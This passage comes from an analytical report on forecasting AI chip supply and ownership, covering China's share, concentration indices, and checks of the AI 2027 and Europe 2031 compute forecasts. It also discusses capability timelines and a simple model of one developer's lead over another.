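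The ownership figure has gaps that bias it in the opposite direction. It covers only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei, and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100e respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central guess is about 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

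The world total already includes these chips, because Nvidia sold them. Epoch assumes they came from its "Other" category of owners. Reassigning them to China would raise its share to 8–9%, with a range of about 7% to 13%, and leave the hyperscalers' share at 71%.

Counting rented chips would raise China's share further. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, domestic production, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk finds this encouraging but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Rented chips are especially hard to count. ChinaTalk put them at more than a third of China's supply in April and, with a new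 model, at about a fifth in November. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that foreign clouds provide 1 million of the 4.6 million H100e available to China in 2026, which is also about a fifth.

Measured concentration also depends on the unit used. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e because Nvidia limited their processing speed to comply with export controls. But H20s have a lot of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, they are arguably better than H100s for running trained models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would more than double China's official total, though a fair comparison would also have to revalue everyone else's chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for this purpose that accounts for memory and the links between chips.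 By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Now take a forecasting question that asks whether China had at least 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the question doesn't name a source, the person who resolves it could choose any of these:

| What the source counts | Period | China's share | At least 10%? |
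|---|---|---|---|
| Known GPU clusters in China | May 2025 | 15% | Yes |
| Chips Chinese companies own, without smuggling | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No |
| The same, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 8–9% (range 7–13%) | Probably not |
| Chips that ended up in China | 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% | Too close to call |
| Chips Chinese companies own or rent | Early 2026 | About 14% (range 9–24%) | Probably |

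A forecaster who knew the true number of chips in every data centre could still score badly on this question if the source used to resolve it had different figures. Forecasts of future shares have the same problem. Over five years, a change of source could easily affect China's measured share more than a real change in its position would.

### Turning shares into an index

The *top-five share* is the sum of the five largest owners' shares of the world's computing power. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how evenly computing power is divided among the five. The top-five share would be 71% if each of the five hyperscalers owned 14.2%, but also if Google owned 51% and the other four owned 5% each.

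The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers, gives more weight to large owners. It is the sum of the squared shares of all *n* owners, in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index has a maximum of 10,000, when a single owner has 100%, and is near zero when there are a very large number of tiny owners. Five equal hyperscalers would contribute about 1,008 to the index. If Google had 51%, the five would contribute 2,701.

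Here are both measures for a set of rounded shares close to Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025:

| Owner | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 289 |
| Amazon | 13 | 169 |
| Meta | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle | 5 | 25 |
| **Top five** | **71** | **1,229** |

The remaining 29% belongs to many companies, most with no published figures. An analyst who enters "rest of the world" as one owner adds 29² = 841, which makes the HHI 2,070. If the rest consists of 29 owners with 1% each, they add only 29, and the HHI is 1,258. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so the grouping alone would move AI chip ownership into that category. The top-five share is 71% in both cases, as long as "rest of the world" isn't counted as one of the five owners.

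The HHI is much less uncertain than these two results suggest. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, with about 4%. If nobody else outside the top five has more than that, the most concentrated possibility is seven owners with 4% and one with 1%, which adds 113 to the HHI. The true HHI for these shares must then lie between 1,229 and 1,342.

Grouping matters less for countries, because one country dominates. With 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else, the HHI is 5,608 if everyone else counts as one country and 5,302 if they are 18 countries with 1% each. Whoever writes a question about the HHI therefore has to specify whether the owners are companies or countries. For companies, the HHI could include only those with published estimates, so that nobody has to guess who owns the rest. With the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave (4%) and xAI (3%), it is 1,254.

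## Forecasting the supply of AI chips and who will hold them

Forecasts of who will hold the world's AI computing power usually start by estimating the total. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), an April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*, does this and then divides the total among companies. It stops at December 2027, well short of five years ahead. But it gives a number for every step, and anyone can now check the numbers for 2025.

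### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Dean treats growth in supply as the product of two factors. *Chip efficiency* is the processing speed of a given area of chip, and *chip production* is the total area that factories make each year.

Dean projected that chip efficiency, or speed relative to chip size, would keep growing at its historical rate of 1.35-fold a year, and checked this against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 but about 2.4 times as large. That is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, or 1.35-fold a year.

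AI chip production depends on processors, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins them. Dean doubted that processors would run short before 2028, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Packaging and memory were more limited. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which leaves annual growth of about 1.65-fold. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.35 gives 2.23, close to the 2.25-fold annual growth in the forecast.

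| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area, in millions of H100-sized chips | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New computing power, million H100e | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year end, million H100e | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. The stock is a little lower than the running total of new chips, presumably because some old chips go out of use.

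Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third-quarter shipments totaled 2 million H100e, as much as Dean estimates the whole world produced in 2023.

Dean chose the right bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. This rise is consistent with a memory shortage, though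 newer chips also carry more memory.

### Checking the total

Dean projected that 18 million H100e would be "available" worldwide at the end of 2025, which could mean either sold or running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by then, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, so the forecast was 10% too low if Dean meant chips sold. If he meant chips running, the error depends on how long installation takes. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million were running and the forecast was 13% too high. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million were running and it was 50% too high.

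Someone who scored the forecast in January 2026 would also have called it too high, while someone who scored it in May could have called it too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, in data that Epoch published on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Epoch now estimates that sales had reached about 16 million by the end of September 2025, so the January figure probably left out most of the last quarter of 2025.

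Dean's forecast of the growth rate was less accurate than the forecast of the total. Dean forecast that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, from 8.5 million to 18 million, while Epoch estimates that it tripled. If it tripled to 20 million, it began the year at about 6.7 million. Dean's starting figure was therefore too high, which nearly offset the low growth rate. From a start of 6.7 million, that rate would have given only 14 million. Part of the difference in starting points arises because Epoch leaves out some older chips.

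Extending the trend would have given a more accurate forecast. The stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and applying that rate to 6.7 million gives 22 million. But that rate is an average that includes 2025, so a forecaster in April 2025 could not have known it exactly.

Growth has slowed since then, though less than Dean expected. The computing power of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while Dean had forecast 2.2-fold growth for 2026. Dean also considered processing speed a strong proxy for the capacity to run trained models, but it has become a poor one. Capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than processing speed, and by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of that capacity but only half of the raw processing speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report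 on Epoch's data.

Other parts of the forecast missed by more:

- **Power.** Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Stanford's estimate for late 2025 is 29.6 GW, of which the chips themselves account for only 11.8 GW, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Dean got the amount of computing power about right but allowed only half the electricity for it.
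- **Spending.** Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. The bank Goldman Sachs estimates AI-related investment that year at $1.02 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). Goldman's definition is broader. It counts all of the big US technology companies' capital spending above 2022 levels and adds other AI-exposed companies, many of them in Asia, so the true miss is probably smaller than 70%.
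- **The largest training run.** Dean's path has the leading company finishing a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026. The largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. Companies keep these figures secret, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar verdict on its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run.

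### Checking the shares

Dean estimated each company's purchases from its announced spending. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before, and that each H100e would cost about $23,000. Under these assumptions, Microsoft would buy 2.4 million H100e.

The table adds these purchases to Dean's estimates of what each company owned at the end of 2024. The last column uses Epoch's figures, except for Microsoft and Amazon, where it uses rounded shares of a stock of 20 million.

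| Company | Dean's end-2025 stock, million H100e | Later estimate, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Amazon | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **15.3** | **13.9** |

The method worked well for Microsoft and badly for xAI, which had announced plans to spend about $30 billion on AI servers, more than four times what it spent in 2024. An established company's budget is better evidence than a young company's plan to grow that fast.

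The five companies' projected purchases for 2025 also add up to an implausibly large total, 9.7 million H100e out of world production of 11 million. That would leave 1.3 million for everyone else, including Oracle, CoreWeave and all of China. They had 1.75 million in 2024, and their purchases are unlikely to fall while world production more than doubles, as the forecast assumes. This kind of error is easy to miss when estimating each company separately.

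Epoch counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, while Dean counts it among smaller US owners, so comparing their hyperscaler shares requires leaving it out. In Dean's figures, the other four hyperscalers held 62% at the end of 2024. Dean expected their share to be almost unchanged at the end of 2027, at 63%, because xAI would grow to 9% and the leading AI developer would build data centres holding another 6%. Epoch's share for all five hyperscalers at the end of 2025 is 71%, or about 66% without Oracle. Epoch's data shows hyperscalers gaining share so far, but Dean's forecast can't be scored for another year.

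Dean's figures for China's share of the world's computing power look too high for ownership and about right for use. Dean had the four largest Chinese technology companies owning 9% at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027. Epoch's figure for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025 is just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Dean's four-company figure also seems to leave out. For use, which includes rented and smuggled chips, Dean gave 14% in 2024 and about 13% in 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of a stock of 20 million. This agreement is loose because ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment, and its plausible range of 10% to 30% would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

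The forecast for OpenAI was the most accurate. Dean expected the leading developer to use about 1.6 million H100e in the second half of 2025, or 9% of a world total of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million in December, or 9% to 11% of the world total. Dean's starting point was again higher than Epoch's and the growth rate lower. Dean had OpenAI at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and growing 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch has it at 386,000 and growing 4.5-fold. Dean expects the leading company, whether OpenAI or another, to reach 20% of the world total by the end of 2027.

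### Why growth rates don't last five years

If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, it will be 58 times as large after five years. At 3.3-fold, the rate since 2022, it will be 391 times as large. Starting from 20 million H100e, the stock would reach 1.2 billion at the slower rate and 7.8 billion at the faster one. After one year, the faster rate gives a forecast only 47% higher, at 66 million compared with 45 million.

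The date of the starting figure also affects the forecast. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2026 that there were about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But 20 million H100e is Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025, and doubling every nine months from then would give 320 million by the end of 2028.

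Dean expected 2.25-fold growth to slow after 2027 because AI would use so much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity that processors would become the bottleneck. Growth in chip production would then fall from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, in Dean's view. If efficiency keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2030 would be about 660 million H100e, compared with just over a billion without the slowdown.

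Older forecasts show what happens when a trend meets a limit like this. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It warned that past trends could not show how long this would continue. If the trend had lasted five more years, training compute would have grown about 200,000-fold. If computing power per dollar had grown 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run would have risen from $10 million to about $380 billion.

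In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the trend could last a few more years at most and that the slowdown might already have begun. They cited the cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making huge numbers of chips work together. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling would end, but rapid growth continued. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range from fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling roughly every five months, or about 3,100-fold growth in five years. Anyone who extended OpenAI's trend from 2018 would have overestimated five-year growth about 65-fold.

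Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips partly because leading developers have taken a larger share of that supply. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch argues that this can't continue for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and reach 84% after five years. It would pass 100% in the sixth year, so those growth rates can't both last that long.

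In practice, they would probably fail sooner. In this example, everyone else's computing power still doubles in the fourth year but grows by only 28% in the fifth. Google and Meta would have to slow their expansion sharply just when AI was most valuable. If everyone else kept tripling their computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 51% of the total after five years. A forecaster who extends a company's growth rate therefore also needs to work out how much that growth would leave for its competitors.

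Once the leaders hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically. Slower growth would not stop progress, because chips would keep improving and a constant budget would still add to the stock.

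Long construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for lead times. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the trends in computing power, investment and energy can all continue to 2030, and that a change in investors' mood or in regulation is a more credible reason for them to break. So far spending supports the faster view. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

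### A live forecast to 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, projects that the world's AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It projects that annual growth will slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

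| Region | Share of AI data-centre power now | Share in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not stated | Just under 70% |
| China | About 11% | About 15% |
| Europe | About 5% | Just over 5% |
| Rest of the world | Not stated | About 11% |

The estimate for Europe is the sum of known and announced data centres, almost 21 GW by 2031, and assumes that companies will complete most of the announced projects. China's share comes from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. For the rest of the world, announced projects of a gigawatt or more add up to 24 GW, while 11% of the total would be about 41 GW. The US figure is whatever remains, so every error in the other three affects it.

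The forecast of 370 GW for the world total depends on how many EUV machines will make AI chips. Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031. Adding the 340 GW needed would take 39% to 44% of that capacity, which is less than the half that Europe 2031 describes as a conservative limit for AI. That limit is optimistic by the figures of Enverus, an energy data company, which show AI using only 20% to 25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and about 30% in 2030. If both are counting in the same way, a 30% share would add no more than about 260 GW, and the total would fall well short of 370 GW.

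Other forecasts for 2030 differ even more. In 2025, the AI Futures Project projected 435 GW. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 100 GW and cited a RAND report with forecasts from 45 to 327 GW. Europe 2031's path implies about 300 GW. The 100 GW estimate already looks low, because the world would pass it in mid-2027 at the present growth rate of about 2.2-fold a year.

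Europe 2031 measures shares in gigawatts because it focuses on the United States and Europe, which use the same chips. The unit matters much more for China, whose 11.5% share in gigawatts is only about 5% in H100e because its chips do less work per watt. A 15% share in gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% in H100e if that efficiency gap stayed the same, or 15% if Chinese chips caught up completely. A forecaster who used Europe 2031's gigawatt figure to answer a question about H100e could therefore be off by a factor of two even if the figure was exactly right.

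Scoring the forecast would require more detail. It includes no probabilities and doesn't specify whether "by 2031" means the start or the end of the year, which matters because growing from 30 to 370 GW takes 1.65-fold annual growth over five years but only 1.52-fold over six. The forecast also relies heavily on the AI Futures Project's work, so if both turn out to be right, they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

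The project also includes a policy scenario in which Europe aims for 15% of the world's AI computing power. The US share would fall by about 9 percentage points, mostly because US companies would build in Europe instead, and China's would fall by about 1.5. The project doesn't estimate how likely Europe is to adopt this policy.

### From single numbers to distributions

Dean and Europe 2031 mostly give one number for each quantity. A forecaster can get a probability distribution instead by replacing each input with a range and running a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges. Epoch uses this method for its ownership figures.

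Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges for Dean's two factors are 1.25- to 1.45-fold annual growth in chip efficiency and 1.35- to 2-fold annual growth in chip production. If the two are independent and the ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, annual output of computing power grows 2.2-fold a year in the median case, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 2.7. If each simulated future keeps the same growth rate for five years, median output grows 53-fold, with a 90% range from 19 to 152. If the simulation draws new rates every year, good and bad years partly cancel, and the range narrows to between 33 and 85. The right width is probably somewhere between these two, because some shocks, such as a delayed factory, affect only one or two years, and others, such as a lasting shortage of EUV machines, affect all five.

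Simulation can also change the median. Chipmakers need both packaging and memory, so the scarcer one limits production. Dean expected each to allow 1.65-fold growth a year and used that figure for production. But if the two vary independently, each with the range above, the scarcer one allows median growth of only 1.54-fold a year. After five years at that rate, output is 28% lower than it would be with 1.65-fold growth. The difference is smaller if the same events affect both industries.

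Owners' shares of computing power must add up to 100% in every simulated future. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw an amount of computing power for each owner and divide it by the total. Where supply is limited, the forecaster can draw the total supply first and then scale everyone's purchases to fit.

In Dean's figures for 2025, the five companies wanted 9.7 million H100e and total supply was 11 million. If everyone else had wanted twice what they got in 2024, they would have asked for 3.5 million, bringing total demand to 13.2 million. Cutting all orders by the same proportion to match supply gives the five companies 8.1 million and everyone else 2.9 million. A company with long-term contracts or its own chip designs would lose less than the others, so a better model would give each buyer a different priority.

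The forecaster should also check that the figures for ownership and use are consistent in every simulation. Dean has xAI owning 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2027 and using all that it owns, but gives its share of use as 12%.

Epoch AI used a similar simulation in its 2025 report on compute thresholds to project how many notable AI models would use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. This matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models above a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch projected the cost of the largest training run, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then drew other models from the historical distribution of training compute below that of the largest run. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2030, compared with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive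 one.

Epoch found that the world could not supply enough electricity for all the models in its first projection, so it cut its estimate of the largest cluster's 2030 cost by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 GW for training alone, nearly twice what Europe 2031 expects for all AI in 2031.

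Epoch then changed one input at a time to see which mattered most. By 2030, the total number of models and the spread of training compute among them matter more than investment, while chip efficiency and the length of training runs hardly matter. The published 80% ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty, because Epoch holds investment and the number of models fixed within each scenario and gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

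The researchers also ran a hindcast over five years, which is rare in this field. Using only data up to 2019, they projected the number of new AI models above each of four high compute thresholds in 2024 and missed by 8.5 models on average. With data up to 2022, the average miss was 5. For this test, they extended the trend in training compute instead of rebuilding it from investment and chip prices, so the hindcast tests a simpler forecasting method than the one behind the 2030 projections.

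## Forecasting capabilities and the lead of one developer over another

Some forecasters predict AI capability by extending a trend in past scores. Others extrapolate from AI companies' revenue, or from how much AI speeds up research. The most elaborate models simulate how computing power and research labour produce better AI. Forecasters built all of these methods to predict how capable the world's best AI will be, so predicting one developer's lead over another takes a further step.

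### Extending a trend

Forecasters need only a list of scores and dates to extend a trend. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, fitted a line to the scores of models that were the best in the world at release. On the scale in their paper, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line by three years gave a projected score of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

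To make that score easier to interpret, the researchers converted it into METR's time horizon. In their fit, each extra unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, so at 0.55 units a year the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion magnifies small errors. If the true trend is 0.45 units a year, the time horizon will be a third of the forecast after three years and a sixth after five.

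On the same trend, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress, which is a rough measure of how close the race was. Google DeepMind, whose models the method ranks, funded the work and employs two of the five researchers.

A trend line leaves out the causes of progress, so it can't show what happens if one of them changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds one cause, compute. In its model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute grows at half its past rate (on a logarithmic scale), so does the time horizon. A four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the time horizon would grow 181-fold in five years instead of 33,000-fold. The researchers call one of their assumptions contestable, because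 it rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips.

### Extrapolating from revenue

Revenue is easier to observe than capability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a report on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If it tripled each year instead, it would reach that level in late 2033, and if it doubled each year, in 2038.

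Extrapolating AI revenue is poorly suited to forecasting when AGI will arrive, because earlier fast-growing technology industries all levelled off eventually and it is unclear how much revenue would show that AGI had arrived. It is even less suited to forecasting one developer's lead over another. A company that keeps its best model for its own research earns no sales revenue from it, and a company with a slightly worse model can earn more by charging less.

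### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Some of its parameters come from data and the rest are guesses. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms let a developer get the same performance from half the training compute, its effective compute doubles.

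The simulation has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The researchers guess what time horizon such an AI would have, then use METR's trend to estimate the effective compute it needs. The simulation allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for help from AI along the way.
2. **Automating research taste.** *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
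3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. The stage runs to superintelligence, which the researchers define as an AI whose advantage over the best humans is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional.

The feedback comes from an equation for software efficiency, *S*:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so each time software efficiency doubles, developers need 2^β times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. But better software also makes the AI a better researcher. Suppose its research taste doubles *m* times whenever effective compute doubles. If nothing else changes, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and *m* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15%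 longer, and progress slows. If *m* is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits.

Small differences in how much doublings of AI's boost to research speed up or slow down have large effects. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, so five doublings would take 7.4 years if the first took a year. In the project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so five would take 2.8 years. In the new model, doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. The full simulations run faster than these examples because developers also keep adding chips and automating more of their coding.

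### What drives its forecasts

The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. An AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the researchers expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point. The model predicts an Automated Coder in 2029 with the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Assuming exponential growth instead moves the date to 2034, or to 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months. METR's data covers only a few years, which is too short a period to show which assumption is right.

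The developers' other choices matter just as much. With Lifland's median parameters, the *AI 2027* model predicted a "superhuman coder", a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicts it in December 2031. About two years of the difference come from a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model's boost was larger partly because the model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. New time-horizon parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each add about a year. The project says that these modelling changes moved its views more than new evidence did. Because such changes can shift the model's output by five years, it can't support a narrow five-year forecast.

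The forecasters don't fully trust the model either. Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. Kokotajlo added a year. Anyone scoring these forecasts should record the model's output and the personal forecasts separately, to learn whether the adjustments help.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much detail matters by using eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The forecast doesn't rely on the full coding automation and superhuman research taste behind the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios, which suggests that very rapid progress doesn't depend on those details. It still assumes that computing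 power and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project changed how it estimates when coding will be automated. It now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, and some weight to revenue and time horizon. In a simple version of the new method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. With those values, uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

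| Uplift at the start | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

The uplift of 4 is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks understated the effect because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The target of 20 is less arbitrary than a target time horizon, but the starting value is much harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that the AI companies are best placed to track how far AI automates their research but may be reluctant to share the figures.

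Two other changes affect how to score the model. It now includes the time needed to retrain an AI after finding a better algorithm, which makes extremely fast takeoffs less likely. Its developers have also clarified that their dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

### From two trajectories to a lead

Running such a model separately for each developer isn't enough, because developers learn from each other and the same events can affect them all. Suppose developer A is 6 points ahead of developer B on an index like the ECI, and A's own research adds 12 points a year, or one a month. B's own research adds only 9 points a year because its computing power grows more slowly. In the compute-slowdown model above, that would happen if A's computing power grew fourfold a year and B's 2.8-fold.

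B also benefits from A's work. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and developers can train their models on the outputs of a rival's released model, a practice known as *distillation*. Say that whoever is behind makes up half of the gap each year in these ways. Then

next year's gap = ½ × this year's gap + A's own progress − B's own progress.

With these numbers, the gap stays at 6 points, because each year B gains 3 points by copying and loses 3 through its own slower research. Here are six possible futures, each with constant rates for five years. A negative gap means B leads.

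| What happens | A's own progress per year | B's own progress per year | Gap after 5 years, no copying | Gap after 5 years, with copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median case | 12 | 9 | 21 | 6.0 | A by 6 months |
| Chip shortage slows both | 8 | 6 | 16 | 4.1 | A by 6 months |
| B gets more chips | 12 | 11 | 11 | 2.1 | A by 2 months |
| A's research stalls | 9 | 10 | 1 | −1.8 | B by 2 months |
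| B finds a better method | 12 | 14 | −4 | −3.7 | B by 3 months |
| AI speeds up A's research | 20 | 10 | 56 | 19.6 | A by 12 months |

The last column converts the gap from points to months by dividing it by the leader's own rate of progress. When A's research speeds up, its lead in points more than triples but its lead in months only doubles, because A now gains each point faster. The chip shortage shrinks the gap in points but leaves the lead in months almost unchanged. A forecaster therefore has to choose the unit before running the simulation.

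A full simulation would draw thousands of such futures. Suppose each developer's own progress has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points a year. If the two are independent, B leads after five years in 23% of simulations. But many shocks would affect both developers, such as a war over Taiwan, an investment slump or a new algorithm that everyone adopts. If the correlation between their rates of progress is 0.75, B leads in only 7%. Treating the developers as independent would therefore more than triple B's estimated chance of leading. Without copying, B would lead in 16% of simulations if the developers were independent and 2% with the correlation.

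The amount of copying is the hardest parameter to estimate. A steady six-month lead fits the median case, but it would also fit a world in which nobody copies and B's own research is as fast as A's, so past gaps alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. If a new policy stopped all copying, A's lead after five years would be 21 months in the median case but still 6 months in the other.

AI that speeds up research could also help a leading developer extend its lead. Suppose each point of lead adds 0.3 points a year to A's advantage in research speed. The gap would grow from 6 points to 12 in five years and eventually level off at 15. If each point adds 0.7, this effect outweighs copying, and the gap reaches 37 points after five years and keeps growing faster. Kokotajlo expects any one company's lead to be smaller than the fictional leader's in *AI 2027*.

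### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

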